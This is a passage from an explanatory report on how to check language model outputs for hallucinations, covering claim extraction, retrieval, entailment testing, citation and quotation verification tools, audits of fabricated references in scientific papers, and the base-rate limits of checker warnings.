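Developers usually use a language model to split text into claims. The prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) includes instructions to split compound sentences, add nothing new and "prefer recall over precision", meaning it is better to extract too much than to miss a claim. But there is no clear point at which to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York yields two useful claims, but a model could keep splitting until it extracts "California exists".

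Claimify, the method they developed at Microsoft, works through a draft sentence by sentence. A model first removes anything it classifies as unverifiable, such as the remark about Marlow's determination. It then looks for ambiguity and predicts whether readers would agree on the meaning in context. If they would, the model rewrites the sentence clearly and splits it into claims; otherwise, it sets the whole sentence aside.

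Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. They found that 99% of the claims it extracted followed from the original text, compared with 97% for their copy of SAFE's extraction method. The two methods covered almost the same share of the verifiable details, 87.6% and 87.4%. Claimify was much better at leaving out opinions and other unverifiable details, which it did 89% of the time, compared with 26% for SAFE's method.

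Claimify would therefore save a checker many pointless searches, but about one verifiable detail in eight would still go unchecked. It also drops ambiguous sentences even when part of the sentence is clear, which could leave more details unchecked. A developer who used it in a fail-safe would have to treat dropped sentences as unchecked rather than approved.

### Making each claim understandable alone

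The claim "It won her the Harding Medal" is hard to search for until the system replaces "it" and "her" with what they refer to. But the draft sentence it came from names two women, Marlow and Kerr. If the model takes "her" to mean Kerr when the draft meant Marlow, the checker will find that Kerr won the medal and return "supported", and the false statement about Marlow will stay in the draft.

FActScore left pronouns in the claims it extracted. *VERISCORE* gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game", from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. This probably did little harm in biographies, where nearly every fact concerns the same person, but a checker for general use must also handle texts where that isn't true.

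Missing context can also change the verdict on a claim that makes sense on its own. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a podcast guest called John Smith says in an episode about electric vehicles that he supports government regulations. A system that extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations" may find evidence that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false.

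Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often missing context changes the verdict on a claim. They checked each claim twice with Google searches, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible. The verdict changed for 11.5% of the claims extracted by Claimify, slightly less than the 12% to 13% for three other methods.

### Searching and choosing passages

The wording of a search can favour the draft's mistake. If 1931 is the wrong year, a search for "Edith Marlow chemist born 1931" is likely to bring up any page that repeats it, while "When was Edith Marlow born?" favours no particular answer. Gao and colleagues saw this with a draft that said California produced the most peaches of any American state. They found an article that supported the sentence when they searched for it directly, but asking which state produced the most peaches led them to a newer article saying that South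 Carolina had overtaken California.

The system must then choose which parts of the results to show the checker, since reading every page in full would be slow and expensive. RARR divided pages into four-sentence extracts and kept the most relevant one for each question. Short extracts can leave out the words needed to judge a claim. Suppose Marlow's obituary says, "Marlow ran the department from 1971. Only one woman had run the department before her." An extract that ends after the first sentence gives the checker no reason to reject the claim that Marlow was the first woman to run the department.

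*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) measured how the amount of source text affects a checker for claims about traffic law. A serious error meant calling a true claim false or a false claim true. With 75-word extracts, the checker made 15 serious errors on 141 claims. When it was also given more of the surrounding section, it made five. Legal rules often depend on definitions elsewhere in the same section. In a second test on medical guidance, whose paragraphs mostly stand alone, the short extracts did not make the results worse.

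Showing the checker ten rules per claim instead of five raised its accuracy on the traffic claims from 80% to 85%, but doubled its serious errors from five to ten. The checker gave definite verdicts more often, and more of them were badly wrong.

### Testing whether a passage supports the claim

The passage about Kerr's medal shows why the entailment test is difficult. It contains Marlow's name, the medal and the joint work, so a checker that relies on similar wording may accept it as proof that Marlow won. Similar wording can also cause false alarms. Gao and colleagues describe a draft that correctly said the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC. Their search found a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, which shows reruns, and the system changed NBC to MeTV.

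Forcha and colleagues reduced such mistakes by giving the model less to decide. CLAIMGATE retrieves five rules and has the model restate the claim, choose one rule and quote its deciding words. The model then labels the claim and the rule as the same, different or unrelated, and ordinary code turns that label into a verdict. The model can cite only one of the retrieved rules, and if it cites none, the verdict is "not covered".

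On the 141 traffic claims, this design made 5 serious errors, while an earlier version that asked the model directly for a verdict made 13. Most of the earlier version's errors were on true claims containing words such as "can't", "don't need" or "only", which require the model to work out a double negative.

The new design did not prevent every error. One claim gave the speed limit in a Texas alley as 30 miles per hour. The model quoted a rule setting the limit at 15 and still marked the two limits as the same. Forcha and colleagues note that a simple program comparing the numbers would have caught the mistake.

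### Why supplying documents first is not a check

Many products search for documents before the model writes and put them in its prompt. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, makes a correct answer more likely, but it doesn't compare the finished sentences with the documents. Gao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models given retrieved documents added information from elsewhere, ignored the documents or contradicted them.

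The two approaches also search for different things. Before a draft exists, the system can search only for what the user asked about. The documents it finds about Marlow's life may not mention any medal, but the model may still add one from memory. Once the draft exists, the system can search for the medal by name.

Tests of legal research tools suggested early on that supplying documents was not enough to prevent hallucinations. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters had made similar promises. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three of the companies' tools and had people with legal training judge every answer. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

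LexisNexis's tool did best, with 65% of its answers accurate and about 17% hallucinated. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool hallucinated on a third of the questions. Thomson Reuters's other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as often as the LexisNexis tool but failed to give a complete answer to more than 60% of the questions. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. But the two Thomson Reuters tools answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy. The companies have changed their products since then, so these figures are weak evidence about the tools lawyers use now.

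Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, for the opposite of what the court decided. A program that only checked that the case exists would have passed this answer, but one that compared the answer with the text of the decision should have caught the error.

One error by the LexisNexis tool would be harder to catch. The tool described a legal standard for abortion restrictions that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022, and it linked to a real case that described the old standard. An entailment test could well have passed the claim because the cited text supported it.

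Magesh and colleagues' results show that access to a good legal database did not guarantee a faithful answer. They don't prove that checking the draft afterward would have solved the problem. Both companies said they had built in checks of some kind, but neither published enough detail to show whether its tool tested finished answers claim by claim.

*CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds an explicit check after the draft. A large model answers from a set of documents and cites those it used. A smaller model then answers the same question from the cited documents alone. In one example, the large model named two Glenn Ford films but cited a document for only one. The smaller model named only that film, so the system kept that film and searched further for the other. On three sets of questions, the method beat earlier ones by an average of 1.5% to 7%. The gain is modest, but the check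 is useful because a citation that can't lead another model to the same answer is probably a poor one.

### Searching first and checking afterwards

A recent system combines a self-check, a search and a source check. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, built it in four stages:

1. The model answers from memory, splits its answer into claims and scores its confidence in them. If the score is high enough, the user receives this answer and the system does no search.
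2. Otherwise, the system identifies the subject and searches trusted sources for it, such as medical or legal databases. It turns to the open web only if these fail.
3. The model discards documents that don't bear on the question.
4. The model writes a new answer from the remaining documents, splits it into claims and scores how well the documents support them. If the score is too low, the system tries the next group of sources. When none are left, it apologises instead of answering.

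Haque and colleagues ran the system on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, compared each of the system's answers with Llama's ordinary answer and chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers also measured groundedness, the share of claims in the final answers that the retrieved documents supported.

| Question set | Questions counted | Pipeline preferred | Groundedness |
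|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA: who held a post at a given time | 86 | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| MMLU Global Facts: statistics | 50 | 78.0% | 66.9% |
| FreshQA: recent events and false premises | 150 | 64.7% | 84.5% |
| TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | 150 | 54.7% | 84.9% |
| HaluEval: general questions | 150 | 50.0% | 78.8% |

The FreshQA groundedness figure covers only the 34 questions that called for a factual answer. TimeQA began with 150 questions, but the team used up its search allowance and lost 64 of them.

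The win rates show that the system helped most with narrow questions about dates and figures, which a small model is unlikely to have memorised. They measure how often the judge chose the system's answer over Llama's ordinary one, not how often the system was accurate. They also don't show how much the final check contributed. Llama's ordinary answers were written without documents or a check, so the search alone could explain much of the improvement.

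Groundedness is a more informative measure of the check. In four of the five sets, between 14% and 21% of the claims still lacked support after the last stage. One likely reason is that the system gives the whole answer a single score, with a pass mark of, for example, 70, so an answer can pass with a few unsupported claims. A stricter fail-safe would hold back each unsupported claim separately.

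Haque and colleagues attribute the low score on MMLU Global Facts to measurement. These answers contain only two or three claims, so a small difference in units or dates has a large effect on the score. This explanation is partly fair, but a figure for the wrong year is an error if the user asked about a specific one.

Like every self-check, the first stage may give a high score to a falsehood that the model has learned, which then skips the search. On HaluEval, 20% of the questions skipped the search.

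The system can also fail by accepting a false premise in the question. Haque and colleagues call this "False-Premise Overclaiming" and found about 14 cases among the questions on which the judge preferred Llama's ordinary answer. One FreshQA question asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, when he had won only one. The system found reports of Argentina's 2022 victory and confirmed a second win.

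The documents were accurate and relevant, but the system did not test the assumption in the question. Haque and colleagues suggest a separate step before the search to check whether a question's premise is valid. The legal tools handled questions with false premises better and were more accurate on them than on any other kind, although Magesh and colleagues gave credit on those questions for simply reporting that no relevant sources existed.

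### Tracing errors through several steps

Some systems write an answer in stages. To summarise a novel, for example, a model may summarise short sections, combine those summaries into longer ones and condense the result. An error at any stage can carry through to the end. Comparing the final summary with the novel may reveal the error but won't show which stage introduced it.

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) traces each claim backwards. It uses Claimify to split the final answer into claims, then examines the texts the model used to write that answer. A program numbers every sentence in those texts, and a model picks the numbers of the sentences that bear on the claim. The program discards any number it didn't assign, so the model can't invent a quotation. The model then gives a verdict, and the system repeats the process, going one stage further back each time, until it reaches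 the original source or rejects the claim.

Microsoft's *VeriTrail* gives the example of an answer, produced in several stages, that says problems with repairing electric vehicle batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. The text from the previous stage said only that such problems "may also contribute" to slow sales. The VeriTrail system found no better support one stage further back, so it rejected the claim and traced the error to the final stage. With many such results, a developer could see which stage of a product needs fixing.

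Metropolitansky and Larson tested the system on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and on 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. When the system rejected a claim after one failed verdict, it caught 87% of the unsupported claims in the book summaries, but only 44% of its warnings were right. When it required three failed verdicts in a row, it caught 71%, and 76% of its warnings were right. On the news answers, the same change reduced the share caught from 90% to 56%. A medical publisher might accept the extra false alarms that come with rejecting claims after one failed verdict, but that many would soon annoy the users of a general chatbot.

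Giving a model the whole source worked much worse on the books. GPT-4.1 mini caught 18% of the unsupported claims and Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 31%. Both are old models, and current ones may miss less in long texts. Still, the test shows that a checker can have the right page in its prompt and overlook it. Microsoft says it uses VeriTrail only for research and does not sell it.

### How much outside evidence adds

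CLAIMGATE tests the effect of outside evidence more directly, because Forcha and colleagues ran the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, with and without retrieval. The system checks what people say in conversation rather than what a model has drafted, but the checking works in much the same way.

In the allergy study, the system checked 148 claims, such as that people with egg allergies can't have a flu vaccine. It could draw on 280 passages from American health agencies and drug labels. Retrieval raised its accuracy from 0.561 to 0.878 and reduced serious errors from 20 to five. On the 141 traffic claims, retrieval raised accuracy from 0.596 to 0.801 and again reduced serious errors from 20 to five.

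The accuracy figures somewhat exaggerate the benefit. With retrieval, the model got 130 of the allergy claims right instead of 83, a gain of 47. But for about 21 claims the correct verdict was "not covered", meaning that the collection didn't settle the question. A model can't reliably give that verdict without seeing the collection. Even if all 21 contributed to the gain, about 26 of the extra correct verdicts came from claims that the documents did settle. The fall in serious errors doesn't have this problem, because it covers only claims that were clearly true or false according to the documents.

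Without retrieval, most of the model's serious errors came from rejecting true but recent guidance. In 2023, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its advice on flu vaccines for people with egg allergies, and the model still relied on the old advice.

The model's main weakness in this experiment was its reading of the passages, and better searching would have done little for this collection. When Forcha and colleagues made sure that the right passage was always among the five shown to the model, accuracy rose only to 0.892 and the number of serious errors stayed at five. In four of the five serious errors in the main test, the model had the right passage but quoted the wrong sentence from it.

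These conditions favoured retrieval. The researchers wrote the claims themselves and chose a small collection of official text that usually contained the answer. On the open web, the system would also have to handle unreliable pages. A much larger model than Qwen2.5-7B would probably do better without retrieval, which would narrow the gap on long-settled facts. But no model's training data can include rule changes made after it was trained. The case for a source check is therefore strongest in fields such as medicine and law, where official rules change and anyone can look up the current version.

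### Checking against structured records

Official guidance is written in prose, so a model has to interpret it to check a claim against it. When the facts come from a database or a calculation, a program can do part of the check by fixed rules.

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested this on credit card recommendations. A conventional program calculates which cards suit a customer's spending, and a language model writes the explanation. With each claim, the model must also list the records, names and numbers on which the claim relies. VERITYGATE then applies four rules:

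- Every record that the claim cites must exist.
- Every card, category or currency it names must be on the list of allowed names.
- Every number must exactly match one in the records, apart from the whole numbers 0 to 3, which always pass.
- The cited record must be of the right type. A claim that a card's annual fee is worth paying, for example, must cite the record that calculates the break-even point.

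This check doesn't use a language model, so the same input always gives the same result. A similar rule would catch the invented earnings figures that OpenAI disclosed.

Before any repair, VERITYGATE rejected 80.3% of the claims by GPT-4o mini and 47.9% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, although both models had received all the evidence. Gupta stresses that these are not fabrication rates. After one attempt at repair, every claim by Sonnet that still failed had cited the wrong type of record, and only one also contained a number that failed. GPT-4o mini, the weaker model, made many errors with numbers, but some were only differences in format. For example, the program rejected 2400.0 because the record contained 2400.00. A developer could easily remove this false alarm.

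Exact rules can also miss errors. The rule checks that a number appears somewhere in the records, but not that it belongs to the card in question. If the model swapped the annual fees of two recommended cards, both numbers would pass.

A larger gap is that VERITYGATE checks only what the model has listed, so a false statement in the explanation passes if the model leaves it off the list. Gupta found one such case when three people reviewed 25 claims. The program had passed a claim because the list beside it was empty, and all three reviewers rejected it. Gupta therefore suggests checking the explanation as well, but anything the fixed rules can't cover would again need the entailment test, with its errors.

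## Checking that cited works and quotations are real

Made-up references are among the easiest fabrications to detect, because a program can search for the title, identifier or quoted words exactly as they stand. To check a birth date, by contrast, a system has to find a page that mentions it and work out what the page means. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose scientific references for a very large audit because a cited work either exists or doesn't.

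### Existence, details and support

A real work can still be the wrong one to cite. Suppose a draft about Edith Marlow, the invented chemist from the earlier examples, includes the claim that her method for separating rare earth metals won her the Harding Medal, and cites the 1968 paper in which she and Ruth Kerr published the method. The paper exists, and its title, authors and year are correct in the draft. But the paper doesn't support the claim, because it was published before she won the medal.

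A checker therefore has three separate questions to settle:

- Does the work exist?
- Are its details right?
- Does it support the claim?

Researchers have not agreed on whether wrong details alone make a reference a fabrication. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, counts as fabricated a reference whose title and conference were real but whose authors were all wrong. A reader could still find that paper by its title, so the error does less harm than an invented work, although the real authors lose credit. Wholly invented works seem to be more common. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 fabricated references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The analysis classed 66% of them as total fabrications.

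### Looking up a reference

A full check has four steps:

1. Resolve the identifier. Most recent journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that the publisher registers for one work. The program sends the code to a public service and gets back either the registered work or an error. For a web page, it requests the address.
2. Compare the details. The program compares the title, authors and year in the registered record with those in the draft. If the draft gives no identifier, the program searches for the title in databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.
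3. Search for the quotation. If the program can get the full text, it searches for the exact words, ignoring differences in line breaks and quotation marks.
4. Read the passage. The checker finds the relevant part of the work and applies the entailment test.

A simple program can do the first three steps in most cases, while the last usually needs a language model. Comparing details can be difficult because people abbreviate titles, reduce first names to initials and change the list of authors between versions of a paper. The program has to allow for these differences, but if it allows too many, it may match "Attention Is All You Want" to the well-known paper "Attention Is All You Need".

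Zhao and colleagues' program found 95.1% of the references in their audit simply by searching for titles in an index built from two databases. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and cleaned up badly formatted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Most references that failed the first search were therefore not fabrications.

### How well reference checkers perform

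In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a test set to compare reference checkers. It has 2,526 references, 1,036 genuine and 1,490 false. Nearly all the genuine ones come from five machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2023, and the researchers confirmed that each title appeared in at least two databases.

The researchers made most of the false references by changing genuine ones according to fixed rules, such as replacing the authors with those of another paper. They generated others with a language model, wrote some by hand to evade particular checks, and collected 108 from real incidents. The set covers 14 types of error, grouped into three tiers by how much work a person would need to detect them.

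| Tier | Work needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | One lookup or none | A DOI that leads nowhere; an invented conference; a publication year in the future |
| Medium | Comparing several details | Real authors with an invented title; a real paper with the wrong authors; a real DOI with false details |
| Hard | Searching several sources or noticing a near match | A title with one or two words changed; an invented paper with realistic details |

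HALLMARK tests whether references exist and have correct details, but not whether they support the claims that cite them. The table below gives results for the 1,119 references in its main public set. "From memory" means the model judged each reference without searching. The costs are estimates based on list prices, and a few of the times come from a second set of references.

| Checker | False references caught | Genuine references flagged | Cost per 1,000 | Typical time for each |
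|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | Almost nothing | 1 second |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | At least $3.30 | 11 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | $3.00 | 7 seconds |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | $1.55 | 2 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | $0.25 | 7 seconds |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | $5.61 | 9 seconds |
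| bibtex-updater, a rule-based program | 82.0% | 5.1% | Almost nothing | Not recorded |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99.0% | 3.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

With help from simple tests for impossible dates and placeholder names, the DOI lookup caught 57% of the easy cases, 12% of the medium ones and 9% of the hard ones. Without those tests, it caught only DOIs that led nowhere. The lookup can't test an invented paper that has no DOI, and fewer than half of the genuine references had one. If a model attaches a real DOI to false details, the DOI still resolves normally. Comparing the registered record with the draft would catch that error with almost no extra effort.

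Models working from memory caught far more, but most also flagged many genuine papers they didn't recognise. On a separate set of papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%. Almost every model was worst at detecting titles with a word or two changed and authors swapped between real papers, because finding these errors requires exact knowledge of the original.

### What agentic checking adds

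In agentic checking, the model decides which databases to search. In this test, it could make up to five searches for each reference. This let GPT-5.1 catch 97% of false references, up from 84%, but it cost about 3.6 times as much and flagged nearly half of the genuine references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 99% when it could call bibtex-updater as a tool, but its false alarm rate was 43%, compared with 13% from memory in tests from the same period. The estimated cost rose from $3.00 to $13.25 per 1,000 references.

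Kim and colleagues trace the false alarms to the models' tendency to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some genuine papers. To test this, the researchers applied fixed rules to searches of three databases. Flagging a reference if any database lacked it caught 84% of the false references but also flagged 73% of the genuine ones. Flagging it only if all three lacked it cut false alarms to 5% but caught only 25% of the false references, because many of these used the title of a real paper.

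It is better to look for contradictions as well as absences. The tool bibtex-updater does this, and the most accurate system in the table runs it first and passes only the unclear cases to a language model. In the main test, it passed on 237 of the 1,119 references. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test's categories, so they present these results as an upper limit and leave them out of their ranking.

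Another test used 341 references that ChatGPT wrote in 2023 and other researchers checked by hand. bibtex-updater caught all 139 invented works but only three of the 12 references that gave a real article the wrong authors. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater as a tool caught 97.5% of the false references it gave a verdict on and flagged only 4.5% of the genuine ones, compared with 47% in the main test, so agentic checking doesn't always produce many false alarms. The genuine references here were ordinary journal articles, which databases cover well.

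The usefulness of a warning also depends on how many references are false. Suppose a conference screens 1,000 references, of which 20 are false. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from memory, would catch about 18 of the false references but also flag 158 genuine ones, so roughly nine warnings in ten would be wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 were false, about seven warnings in ten would be right.

Chatbots that cite from memory may be closer to the second case. Zhao and colleagues list experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models fabricated between 20% and 91% of the references they wrote. A false alarm also does less harm inside a chatbot, where it may lead only to another search, than at a conference, where it means accusing a named author of misconduct. HALLMARK's warnings about false alarms therefore apply more strongly to conferences than to developers.

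### Fabricated references in scientific papers

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. They estimated fabrication by measuring how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025, this increase had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, a site for research papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site for social science and law. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

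*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that an audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. That is much lower than Zhao and colleagues' estimate of about 8,000 in August 2025 alone for PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical articles. The *Lancet* audit covered only references with PubMed identifiers, as Practical Neurology notes, and its validation did not measure how many fabrications it had missed. Its count is therefore closer to a minimum, while Zhao and colleagues' figure is a statistical estimate that doesn't identify individual fabrications.

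Both audits found a steep rise in fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference grew from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *The Lancet* has since issued an erratum for the audit, so the exact ratios call for some caution. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 computational linguistics papers from 2024 and 2025 with at least one fabricated reference, half of them from a single conference, EMNLP 2025.

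Human review has not stopped fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85% of the fabricated references remained. Most affected papers contain only a few among real ones, so a reviewer who checks a handful will probably miss them.

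Automated audits make mistakes too. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first reported that 17% of the references in a group of AI survey papers were fabricated. Rechecking the reference lists of 50 papers from the source files lowered the figure to about 0.14%, because most of the apparent fabrications had come from errors in extracting and classifying the references. Similarly, in *Testing Our Foundations*, a cautious manual check confirmed the suspicions about 30 of 464 references.

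### How accurately chatbots cite their sources

Papers contain only the references that their writers chose to keep, so they don't show how often chatbots fabricate references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It classed an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of addresses met this definition, though some may have been real because the archive is incomplete. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which writes long reports from many searches, had the highest rate.

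Every broken web address from four OpenAI models with search appeared to be invented. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models did not always take addresses from their search results. If so, a simple program could prevent the problem by comparing each address in the draft with those the search returned.

The researchers also wrote urlhealth, an 83-line program that tests links, and let three newer models use it while answering 435 questions. Broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Elsewhere, the paper classifies 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which is inconsistent with the 0.6%, but either figure is a large improvement. GPT-5.1 also cited far fewer pages with the tool, about 11 per question compared with 46 in a larger test without it.

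A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of the model's final links were still broken. A developer could avoid this by having ordinary code remove failed links instead of relying on the model to do so.

Systems built for a specialist field can be much better at citing real works. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026) found that all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search service, were verifiable, while DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39. The test was small and covered only one condition, but it shows that a product can avoid inventing references, at least within a narrow field.

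News is harder to judge, because a real article can be outdated or beside the point. Twenty-two public broadcasters published a study of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in October 2025. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union's page on the study. DW, the German international broadcaster, reported that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% contained major factual errors.

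Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found better results in February 2026. They gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, most less than a day old. Four scored above 90%, while GPT-5 scored 85%. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17% on average when the chatbots answered without options. Comparing the two studies doesn't show how much chatbots improved, because the broadcasters assessed whole answers, including their sources, while this test scored single facts.

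More than 70% of the chatbots' errors came from finding the wrong source or no relevant one. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and they were less accurate than in the other five languages. An existence check would have passed those citations, because the Wikipedia pages are real.

### Quotations in *The Future of Truth*

In May 2026, the New York Times found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's book about how AI affects truth. The Miami Herald also ran the report, under the title *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI*. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and took responsibility for the errors. Four of the cases would need different checks.

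The book attributes two quotations to *How Emotions Are Made* by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. The work is real, but Barrett said the words don't appear in it. A program with the full text could have found this quickly, while one that checked only the title and author would have passed both quotations.

Another quotation is real but credited to the wrong source. Rosenbaum's book cites Meredith Broussard's book *Artificial Unintelligence*, but Broussard, a professor at New York University, said it in a 2023 radio interview. Searching the cited book would have revealed the error, but correcting it would have required a transcript of the interview.

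A quotation attributed to the philosopher Lee McIntyre combined a genuine phrase with words that McIntyre did not recall using. To catch this, a program has to require a match for every quoted phrase, because a search for the genuine phrase alone would succeed.

The journalist Kara Swisher said that a quotation attributed to her in the book about AI and morality was invented. Quotations are the hardest case for a program to check, because nobody has a searchable record of everything a person has written and said. A failed search can show only that the quotation has no known source. That might be enough reason for a careful publisher to remove it, but it wouldn't prove that Swisher never said it.

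In a separate case earlier in 2026, a reporter lost his job for publishing quotations that an AI had invented, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*.

### Whether existence checks could be a minimum safeguard

Developers could adopt existence checks now. The lookups cost almost nothing, mature databases cover most scientific papers, and Rao and colleagues have shown that current methods can remove most broken links from a chatbot's answers. Database searches are best at catching invented works, which are the most common type of error in the documented cases. Products that already search the web could start by testing every link and identifier and comparing the returned title with the one in the draft.

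The main difficulty is deciding what to do when a lookup gives no clear result. Rao and colleagues couldn't classify between 10% and 20% of the links they tested because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When they opened a sample of 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% either worked or led to a real page behind a block. Deleting every unclassified link would therefore remove mostly good ones.

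Counting unclear cases as fabrications also distorts research. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026) examined 500 answers about orthodontics from five models and found hallucinations in 90% of them under its broad definition. Excluding citations that could not be assessed removed 78 answers from that count and lowered the rate to 74%.

Databases are also incomplete. They cover books, older works, legal material and non-English journals less well than recent scientific articles in English, and new papers take time to appear. Access can also change. Kim and colleagues report that Semantic Scholar has restricted its free service and that OpenAlex began requiring an access key in 2026. A checker that treats a refused request as a sign that the paper doesn't exist will wrongly flag genuine works. Restricted access is a bigger obstacle for small developers, because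 large AI companies can pay for access or keep their own copies of the records.

Paywalls make it harder to check quotations than to check that a work exists, because a public record usually gives a work's title and authors but not its text. Developers would need agreements with publishers to search many books and articles. Without those agreements, a system could still confirm that Barrett's book exists but would have to mark the quotations as unchecked.

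Even a perfect check that cited works exist would miss many fabrications. It would pass a real paper that doesn't support the claim, and it would have nothing to test in an answer that cites no sources. If developers checked only references, a chatbot could pass by citing less. Plagiarism Today's *Why You Can’t Fact-Check AI* describes asking six chatbots how the Enlightenment changed ideas about authorship. Only Copilot and Perplexity gave any citations.

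## How checkers fail

A checker can pass false claims (misses) or flag true ones (false alarms). Either error can happen because the checker assesses the claim badly or because the evidence is wrong, missing or open to dispute. The harm these errors do also depends on how often the model makes mistakes.

### Why warnings become less informative as models improve

Suppose every answer contains 20 claims, and a checker catches 80% of false claims and clears 95% of true ones. The table shows its results over 100 answers, or 2,000 claims, from two models. The first model gets 5% of its claims wrong and the second gets 1% wrong.

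| | First model (5% false) | Second model (1% false) |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 20 |
| False claims caught | 80 | 16 |
| False claims missed | 20 | 4 |
| True claims flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80 ÷ 175 ≈ 46% | 16 ÷ 115 ≈ 14% |

The checker is equally accurate in both columns. The second model gives it far fewer errors to catch, but slightly more true claims to flag by mistake. If p is the share of claims that are false, s the share of false claims the checker catches and f the share of true claims it flags, then the share of its flags that are correct is

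ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

As the share of claims that are false shrinks, a larger share of the checker's flags are false alarms. The checker would have to clear about 99% of true claims, instead of 95%, for 46% of its flags on the second model to be correct.

Even a low false alarm rate can put warnings on many correct answers, because it applies to every claim. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, an answer with 20 claims, all true, has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one warning. Users would probably soon start to ignore the warnings.

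The checker still removes most of the errors. Among the claims it passes, the percentage that are false falls from 5% to about 1.1% for the first model and from 1% to about 0.2% for the second.

The example assumes that the checker still catches 80% of errors when the model improves. In practice this percentage may fall, because the remaining errors are more likely to be ones that the author and the checker share.

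### Wrong, copied and planted sources

A checker that reads its source perfectly will still approve a falsehood if the source contains it. A checker can also take a falsehood from a reliable page. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* describes an older case in which Alexa gave false answers and credited them to fact-checkers. Amazon explained that its system had taken statements out of context, including from sites that quote false claims to debunk them.

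Agreement between pages is weaker evidence when the pages copy one another. Suppose a newspaper wrongly prints 1931 as the birth year of Edith Marlow, an invented chemist, and an encyclopedia, a university page and two blogs copy it. A checker that counts pages will find five for 1931 and only one, the birth register, for the correct year, 1913, so it will choose the wrong year.

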